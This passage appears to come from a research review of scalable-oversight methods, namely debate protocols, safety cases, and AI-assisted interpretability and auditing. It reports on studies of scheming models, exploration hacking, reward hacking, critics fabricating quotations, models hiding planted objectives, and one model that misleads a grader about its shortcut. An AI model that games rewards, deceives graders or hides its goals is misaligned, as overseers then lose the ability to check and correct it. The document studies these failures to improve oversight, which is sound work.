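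But the debater has to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. In the software example, the author would have to document why every piece of the program works and answer every plausible objection. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short if an AI judges each step but impossibly long if a person does. The debater can avoid writing it all out by splitting the argument into smaller questions, but this brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

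In the *prover-estimator debate* protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, is the critic, but he only has to say how probable each subclaim is, not which one is false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question small enough for people to answer, and their judgement settles it. If Alice got the direction right, she earns more the further off Bob was.

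In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while holding that exactly one is false, so he gives Alice's conclusion no chance of being true. Suppose for simplicity that the judge can check whichever claim Alice picks. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so if she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Her average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

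Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this protocol has *completeness*, meaning that an honest prover can win if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable. They also prove *soundness*, meaning that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with computing effort comparable to the prover's, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated.

An argument is *stable* if small errors in the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

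$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho \cdot \varepsilon$$

and a small ρ means a stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To reverse the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because a single error somewhere in the chain gives each step only a 10% chance of being the wrong one but always ruins the conclusion.

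Stability strongly affects how much the game rewards honesty. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the chain. Bob's estimates have to be accurate enough for such a small reward to matter. At the same accuracy, going from five subclaims per level to ten multiplies the proof's bound on the computation he needs by about 65,000.

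If the only available argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it even when it is correct. That errs on the side of safety, but a research agent would be much less useful if people had to reject its long chains of delicate reasoning.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error caused by the paper's definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and the revised paper of July 2026 lists them as authors. Geoffrey Irving, one of the three people who proposed debate in 2018, co-wrote the original version, so the error is also some evidence that arguments of this kind are hard to check. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead has a single model prove its claim to a weaker verifier, so no opponent is needed to find the flaw.

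### What a safety case would have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing one or two weeks' worth of human research, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages research by producing false results. To argue that it won't, the company has to defend four claims:

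1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps training the agent on its real work.
4. So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim fails if the agent avoids good strategies on purpose, which is called *exploration hacking*. A model might keep a strong counterargument from people by never using it in training, so training would never reinforce it. Ruling this out requires an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, and nobody knows how to get a robust one. Buhl and colleagues suggest, for example, continuing to train Bob while holding Alice fixed. If Alice's reward then barely falls, she probably wasn't exploration hacking.

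For the second claim, the protocol has to defeat obfuscated arguments, the relevant arguments have to be stable, and the human judgements can't contain large systematic errors. Because people can't judge every debate, in practice a model would imitate their judgements, and that model has to be trustworthy too. Some truths may also have no good step-by-step defence. For example, an experienced researcher may know that a project will fail without being able to prove it.

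The last two claims need a *low-stakes* setting, where serious harm takes many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, makes errors at a rate of 0.1%, and would need ten bad actions to sabotage a paper. It then averages one error per run. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a scheming agent's errors needn't be independent. It could make no errors in 99 runs and 100 errors in the next, with the same average. Buhl and colleagues accept that the argument fails if runs can coordinate, and they worry that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

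They conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques". Even with better techniques, the third and fourth claims would fail in a high-stakes setting, where a few errors are enough to cause disaster. So debate is more plausible as a way to get research from AI in the sweet spot than as a way to make superintelligence safe.

### When a critic helps the judge

Experiments in 2026 give a better idea of how capable the models have to be. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model write answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judge whether each answer was right. In the baseline, called *consultancy*, the stronger model argued for its answer unopposed. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree or disagree.

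The score they used, macro-F1, gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (within noise) |
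| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (within noise) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better or barely better. When judges in the successful pairings reached a correct verdict in a debate, they had nearly always checked the answer themselves. The gpt-oss judge did so in only 16–31% of cases once a critic took part, down from 67–82% under consultancy. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

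All five stronger models were better at checking answers than producing them, solving 60–74% of the problems but classifying 76–91% of answers correctly. Leike's claim that checking is easier therefore held in every pairing, including the two where debate did not help. Debate's success depended on whether the critic could check answers better than the judge.

The gains came mostly from rejecting wrong answers. In the successful pairings, the judge's approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is more valuable for training than approving more correct answers, because approving a wrong answer teaches a model bad reasoning. One critique was enough, since adding rebuttals left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

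With only five pairings, it's hard to know how general this result is. In each pairing, the critic's advantage and the judge's willingness to check were either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability might explain both factors.

### People and AI models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge's mistaken beliefs. They collected 507 human judgements on claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each with three turns of up to 100 words. About half the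 human judges began with a false belief about the general subject.

The 507 judgements covered five conditions. When one person judged one debate on the same claim, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which isn't a significant change. Debate helped, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. A training signal this noisy might still be useful if the errors were random, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy a dangerous model.

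Carro and colleagues found that combining judges' verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves brought no further improvement. Of individual judgements made with at least 75% confidence after a debate, 74% were correct, compared with 61.3% of all judgements in the same sample. A developer could therefore use only the confident verdicts and leave the other questions undecided.

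The effect of debate on AI judges' accuracy varied by model. Without any induced belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (not quite a significant change), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 47.5%. Gemma's result is the most worrying, because debate led it to switch from right answers to wrong ones until it did no better than guessing. Sonnet 4 was still far more accurate than the human judges after debate. Its training data probably included many of the facts, so debate could add little information and had more room to lower its accuracy.

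### Training models by debate

A critic that helps a judge label fixed answers may fail once the model writing the answers can learn to get past both critic and judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge model's verdicts provide the reward.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems and kept the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite unchanged as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress, not for training or judging.

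In the baseline, the author model was trained only to satisfy the judge. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to add comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's own reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received more reward the less the judge believed the author. The judge kept roughly its original reliability for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

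Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap, but the gain was only about two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Someone training a model on a task with no known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop at the peak.

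But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long text. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default. A limit of up to 150 words fixed the problem but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Even then, the critic often quibbled over wording. One version of its instructions told it to accept correct solutions, but the reward overrode that instruction.

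They also weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. The critic then made up quotations and accused the author of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed the critic. Letting the author reply brought accuracy back almost to the level with the normal judge and a single critique. So debate can partly make up for a weak judge, though dishonest criticism sometimes wins.

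Another trial suggests that the judge itself was a bottleneck. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

More reassuringly, when the researchers prompted the author to give wrong answers, training soon taught it to ignore the prompt and solve the problems. They describe this as a mild test. Such a prompt is very different from a goal that a scheming model has reason to protect, and the experiment did not test for exploration hacking.

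### Why the results differ

How well debate works depends largely on what the judge doesn't know. In several earlier experiments, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. According to Elasky and colleagues' review of the literature, the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, which suggests that debate helped partly by passing on information. Carro and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the human judges lacked the relevant facts and learned some from the debate, whereas the AI judges already knew many of them.

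The choice of baseline can also make debate look better than it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in the experiments where debate beat consultancy, researchers had assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A real model would presumably argue for the answer it believed, and a judge who trusted it would do much better. Elasky and colleagues therefore let the author defend its own answer and still found gains, which makes their positive results more convincing. Carro and colleagues used the older kind of baseline, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did no better with debate.

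Training changes how useful a critic is. Elasky and colleagues got good results from critics with no special training, but only in labelling answers. When Kenton and colleagues trained the author against a critic that didn't learn, the results were no better than with no critic, or worse, probably because the author learned to get around a fixed opponent. They also mention a similar experiment by another group in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic exploited the judge more and more. That experiment used easier problems that the model could already mostly solve, so the critic may have had few real mistakes to find and more to gain from inventing them.

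The two studies' findings on rebuttals are more similar than they seem. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals with the normal judge either, and only the weakened judge needed them. Rebuttals are useful mainly when the judge can't tell a bluff from a real objection.

Debaters may not need to compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that having models work together to resolve their disagreements raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, with a particular advantage when the judge was much weaker than the models. However, a cooperative method is vulnerable to scheming, since two copies of a scheming model might cooperate to mislead the judge.

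### A correct verdict from a slanted case

A debater can win honestly and still mislead the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different true arguments can support the same verdict, and a debater can choose among them for its own reasons. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who also wants to blame the people who maintain it can prove that it is unsafe using only evidence that points to neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to believe that the maintainers are to blame, which nobody challenged.

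Holland and colleagues analyze this in a mathematical model of doubly-efficient debate, in which a debater reports probabilities and shifts each one slightly to hint at something else. If the shifts are small enough, the opponent has no grounds to object and the debater's chance of winning barely changes. But the information the hints can convey grows with the number of rounds times the square of the shift, so a debater who halves the shift needs about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount.

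Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over a series of rounds as well as any single error. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average but a consistent slant doesn't, so averaging over 100 rounds can reveal a slant about a tenth the size of one detectable in a single round. The remedy requires more work from the judge and covers only consistent slants.

This result is theoretical, and Holland and colleagues didn't test whether language models behave this way. But an agent doing research would have many opportunities to do so. For example, it could choose experiments that make a promising rival method look useless, and still win a debate about whether its paper contains false claims. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debating such questions may miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. They hope to catch more of these by also debating the agent's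 individual actions.

### Testing debate before relying on it

Debate needs critics that know something the judge doesn't, so it should become more useful as models become more capable. But a more capable author also makes subtler mistakes. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work finding that larger models write better critiques but also produce answers that are harder to critique. More capable models make debate more useful only if their ability to find flaws keeps up with their ability to create them, and obfuscated arguments show that it might not.

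For debates about mathematics and code, models behind the frontier are capable enough. The hardest questions in alignment research are more like the example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) than like competition mathematics. In that example, an agent completes a research project in quantitative social science that even an expert would find very difficult to judge. Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues tested debate on work like that, and both groups are unsure whether their results would apply to it.

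Elasky and colleagues recommend that before relying on debate to label answers, developers check whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge actually tests the critic's claims. Developers can check the judge's testing by reading the transcripts, but comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's requires correct answers, which people lack on the tasks where they need debate most. Rewards can't replace those answers, because in Kenton and colleagues' baseline the reward went up while accuracy went down. In prover-estimator debate, developers could in theory tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had succeeded, but only if the training method finds the right equilibrium, which exploration hacking could prevent.

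Using one model for both roles also creates a timing problem. The first critic able to find the flaws in a dangerous model's research may be another copy of that model, which would leave little time to test the critic. Developers can start earlier by having new models criticise old research whose mistakes are now known. The first version of the prover-estimator paper would make a good test. A developer could give the faulty theorem to a critic whose training data ends before the correction, and see whether it can lead a judge who isn't a complexity theorist to the mistake in the definition of stability.

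## AI-assisted interpretability: how capable the explaining model must be

In a debate, people judge a model by what it writes, and a scheming model can choose what to write. Interpretability researchers look at the computation behind the writing, where it may be harder for a model to hide things. A language model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can easily record activations, but interpreting them is hard because the numbers have no labels.

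Language models also have a lot of artificial neurons. The largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 307,200. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to label them all, and current models are far larger. This is why researchers want AI to do the labeling.

### Labelling one neuron at a time

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2. Their pipeline, which later work still builds on, has four steps:

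1. Run the target model on a lot of text and collect the passages on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show these passages to a helper model and ask it for a short explanation of what activates the neuron.
3. Give a model only the explanation and some text, and have it predict how active the neuron will be on each token.
4. Score the explanation by how well the predictions match the real activations, usually by their correlation.

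Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "She flew from Paris to Tokyo" are 0, 0, 0, 9, 0 and 8. A model given the explanation "city names" might predict 10 for each city and 0 for everything else, and the correlation between its predictions and the real activations would be above 0.99. A model given "European capitals" would predict 10 for Paris only, and the correlation would be 0.69. The pipeline can therefore pick the better explanation without anyone knowing the right answer in advance.

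Most of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and human explanations were better than GPT-4's. More capable explaining models got higher scores, so OpenAI expected the method to improve along with AI. But the method worked worse on larger target models. Developers need explanations of models that keep getting larger, so the method's future usefulness depends on which of these two trends is stronger.

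Even a high score doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the model. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might cause the model to capitalise the next word, or it might be counting sentences. To find out, researchers have to *intervene*, which means changing an activation while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels this way. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their labels implied.

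One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers now train a *sparse autoencoder*, which re-expresses activations as a mix of a few *features* from a large dictionary, and label those features instead. They hope that each feature has a single meaning. They also train models specifically to explain and predict, whereas Bills and colleagues used a general-purpose model. A feature's effects are still harder to describe than what triggers it. The explainer in *SAEExplainer* (2026) could identify what activates features deep in a model, but had increasing trouble describing how they influence the model's predictions.

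### Agents that run experiments

AI agents can now design the interventions too. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this on 84 small artificial *circuits*, groups of components that carry out a task together. They knew in advance how each circuit worked. One circuit reports what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, with one component detecting each x and another computing the average.

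The agent was told which components belonged to the circuit, but not what they did. For each one, it recorded activations, proposed a role and designed an intervention to test the proposal. For example, if a component detects the letter x, replacing its activation on an x with its activation on another letter should change the output as if the letter itself had changed. If the test failed, the agent revised its hypothesis, up to a limit of three.

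| Helper model | Circuits whose task it described correctly | Soundness of its planned tests (0 to 2) | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

The weakest helper did much worse than the others, but the three strong ones were good at different things. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half its code failed. The strong models' hypotheses almost always followed from what they had observed, so most failures came later, in testing. Without the testing stage, Gemini's accuracy fell from 83% to 69% and Claude's from 75% to 65%.

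Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, an agent with no prescribed procedure. It described the tasks as accurately as the structured agent running on the same model, but intervened in only 15 cases. In four others, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the target model. A correct explanation therefore does not show that the agent tested it.

The ranking changed on a circuit from a real model, the ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, the best on the artificial circuits, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that merely correlate with the answer for causes. This is only one circuit, but it suggests that developers shouldn't choose an explaining model by its score on artificial circuits.

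Letting the explaining model run its own experiments doesn't always improve its explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.1 explained six circuits that people had already studied. As an agent, it made about 14 tool calls per component but did no better overall than when it received a fixed set of results and answered in a single response.

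They also found that agreement with human experts is a poor measure of success. Opus 4.1 seemed to have memorised the published explanation of at least one circuit, and it could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the human explanations were also doubtful. One component had the published label "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one, but it attended most to that token in only 42% of 150 examples. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert, which checks whether components with the same description can replace each other.

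In both studies the helper was far more capable than the target. According to *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), agents of this kind should form sharper hypotheses and design better tests as language models improve. That is plausible if the target stays the same, but in practice targets will improve too.

### Auditing agents and planted flaws

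Auditing a model is a less well-defined job than explaining a given circuit, because the auditor has to find out whether anything is wrong at all. Researchers test auditors by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether the auditors find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts a blind exercise in which Anthropic had four human teams investigate a model that had learned to exploit errors in the *reward model*, the AI that scored its answers during training. Three teams found the hidden objective.

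AI agents did worse at first. An agent Anthropic tested in 2025 found the root cause in 10–13% of investigations, or 42% when another agent combined findings from several of them, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a different agent that held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

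Sheshadri and colleagues made a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. They report that, after the stronger form of this training, the models confessed on about 1–2% of prompts. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

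The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful extra tool had another model write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, which raised success to 58% without looking inside the target. Tools that read or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets, but made the agent slightly worse on targets with the stronger training against confession.

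Often the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target secretly cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only worked for the given tests. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong clue, features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, a summary described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

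Internal evidence can still help an agent investigate a model. On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent's successes rose from one run in 16 to eight with sparse autoencoder features, and to 14 with a model trained to describe activations. However, two tools that used only the target's outputs reached 15. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of their tools, but they didn't test a more capable agent.

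### Models that put activations into words

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes the activations of another model, the target, as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles by training copies of the target on about a million examples, then tested them on models that had learned to keep secrets. One kind of target gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though it was not trained on activations from secret-keeping models.

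*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that these oracles often give made-up or vague answers. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text. Bauer and colleagues improved the training in four ways, but the gains in capability were marginal.

A more capable model isn't necessarily better at explaining another model's activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored the descriptions by the correlation between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100. A copy of the target scored 49.7. Llama-3.1-70B, with nearly nine times as many parameters, scored only 12.6, but it reached 33.8 after the researchers first trained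 a translation between the two models' activations. Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model of similar size to the target, scored 21.1. Familiarity with the target's activations mattered more than general ability, although the 70B model's improvement suggests that the unfamiliar format was part of its problem.

The most ambitious method so far also uses copies of the target. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy to turn an activation into a few short paragraphs and another to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs. Both get better by making the rebuilt activation closer to the original, so nobody needs to know the right explanation. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

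$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activation}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

A perfect score is 1, and the autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations showed that the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then suspected that some training prompts had been translated into English without their answers, and they found examples. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a programming shortcut it was told to avoid and added a line saying it hadn't. According to the explanations, this was meant to mislead a grader, which the model hadn't mentioned in its visible reasoning.

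The method also helped an auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same kind of hidden objective that Anthropic's human teams had looked for. The agent could find the root cause with the autoencoder, without seeing the target's training data.

But the explanations contain many false statements about the text the target was reading, and more training doesn't make them rarer. An explanation might correctly identify the subject as a Korean dynasty but name a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and put more weight on statements that recur across several tokens.

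### What causal tests can replace

An explaining model needs the skill to form the right hypothesis, concepts rich enough to describe what the target model is doing, and the honesty to report what it finds. Causal tests are most useful as a replacement for honesty, because if an explanation predicts what an intervention will do, people can run the intervention and check the prediction without trusting the explaining model.

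Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyming couplet that Opus 4.6 was about to finish with the word "rabbit". The explanation of the model's activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". If the explainer had invented the plan to write "rabbit", this edit probably wouldn't have changed the rhyme to fit "mouse".

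This matters because a copy of the target has the most suitable concepts for explaining it, but may also share its scheming. The audit of the Haiku 3.5 model offers some encouraging evidence. The autoencoder started as a copy of a model trained to conceal its objective, but its explanations still revealed that objective. Training rewards the copy for including whatever helps to rebuild the activation, so leaving out useful information lowers its reward. But the original model had learned to conceal its objective only in conversation. A scheming model that understood how people were reading its activations might be harder to catch.

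Two copies could also develop a private code that lets them rebuild activations from text that misleads people. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

#### Explanations that leave something out

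Testing what an explanation includes doesn't reveal what it omits. Suppose a component responds to city names and to a secret phrase that appears in one text in 100,000, but an explainer reports only the city names. If people check this explanation on 1,000 random texts, there is about a 1% chance that the phrase appears in any of them. The explanation passes the other 99% of the time, whether the explainer omitted the phrase deliberately or by mistake.

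The fraction of variance explained gives some warning that an explanation is incomplete, but it doesn't show what is missing. Because it is an average, it would hardly change if the explanation left out a rare trigger. An explainer can also miss something important just by reading the wrong part of the model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a later layer of the Haiku 3.5 model, the explanations mentioned individual biases but not the hidden objective that connected them.

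#### Labels that are too vague to test

A test provides little support for an explanation if other plausible explanations predict the same result. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, an agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to disable part of the component and see whether spam detection got worse. But that would probably happen with any component that matters for spam detection, including one that recognises spam words one at a time, as this one did.

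The same problem affects a more important claim about Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their explanations to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote down any suspicion. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as expected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the same drop would occur if the model's state represented only how artificial a prompt looks. This matters because a model that merely notices odd formatting has no particular reason to behave better. A more decisive test would separate suspicion of a test from noticing an artificial prompt, for example by using a natural-looking prompt in which the model is openly told it is being tested.

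Limiting what an explainer can use can make its claims more specific. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compresses a target model's activations at each token into 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and a second model answers questions using only those concepts. People can then see which concepts an answer relied on. When the target refused a harmful request, its stated reason was concern for the user's safety. The second model attributed the refusal to legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active. But these concepts need labels too. When the target assumed that a user was male, the relevant concepts had labels referring to the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which are little help in working out what the target had inferred.

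#### Finding the right idea

Causal tests replace much less of the skill needed to come up with a hypothesis. They can reject a wrong one, but the auditing agents often failed because they never thought of the right one. Making more guesses helps somewhat, as the improvement from 10–13% to 42% suggests, provided that each guess takes little effort to check.

Tests can't supply missing concepts either. OpenAI warned in 2023 that some neurons might represent ideas people have no words for. Even when the words exist, an explainer may fail to use them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words. A model with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input, may be unable to say what that input is, even if other interpretability tools can detect it. Giving such a model more chances to explain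 itself wouldn't help.

### Whether an older model can explain a newer one

None of the studies had a weaker model explain a much stronger one. They therefore provide little direct evidence for the hope that interpretability can stay ahead of AI progress because developers can always use last year's model, which they know well, to explain this year's.

| Study | Helper model | Target model | Did a stronger helper do better? |
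|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-2 | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | Four recent models | Small circuits and Llama-3-8B | The weakest did worst, with no clear order among the rest |
| Haklay and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | Models with up to 7 billion parameters | Not tested |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | Five models, including a copy of the target | Llama-3.1-8B | No, close relatives of the target did best |
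| Karvonen and colleagues | Copies of the target | Four models, including Llama 3.3 70B | Not tested |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Copies of the target | Three Claude models, up to Opus 4.6 | Not tested |

Some indirect evidence suggests that an older model can explain a newer one if the two are closely related. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the earlier Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B almost as well as a copy of the target did (49.3 versus 49.7). *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder still works well after light additional training of the target. A developer could therefore keep using a trusted explainer through a series of small updates. But Qwen3-8B's much lower score suggests that a model built from scratch would need a new explainer, or at least a good translation of its activations into a form the old one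 can use. Even a perfect translation wouldn't give the old explainer concepts it lacks.

The pessimistic view is that understanding falls further behind as models become more complex. Early results on GPT-2 suggested this, but recent results are less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders on three Claude models. The one for Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance than those for the two smaller models, but its explanations did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information the researchers knew to be there. The autoencoders had different amounts of training, so these differences may not be due to model size alone.

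Computation is a more definite limit. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript, at one layer, takes about five million tokens. Agents can easily produce longer transcripts. Sparse autoencoders and simple classifiers need far less computation, so a developer could use them to scan everything and generate explanations only for suspicious passages. But any passage those tools failed to flag would then go unexplained.

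Small and medium-sized models already help people find problems worth investigating, so this use doesn't require a frontier model. Showing that a model has *no* serious hidden flaw is much harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, expects that a target model would struggle to hide deception from a sufficiently capable agent with diverse tools. But on Sheshadri and colleagues' hardest targets, nine of the 12 extra tools made the agent perform worse than it did with conversation alone. A much better agent might reverse that result, but it might have to be about as capable as the models people are worried about.

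If audits don't keep up with the models, developers may not notice. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how measured alignment can stay level while true alignment falls. Suppose one model behaves well in 90 of 100 situations and has hidden failures in the other ten. An audit finds five of the failures, and the developer, unaware of the other five, calculates that the model is 90/95, or about 95%, aligned. The next model has 20 hidden failures but is harder to audit, so the developer finds only a quarter of them and calculates 80/85, or about 94%. True alignment has dropped by ten percentage points, but the measured figure has dropped by less than one.

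To correct for this, a developer needs to know what share of failures its audits miss. It could estimate that share by planting flaws in every new model and counting how many the auditors find. But Sheshadri and colleagues think flaws planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own, so the estimate would probably be too low.

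## AI control: a method that works only below a capability ceiling

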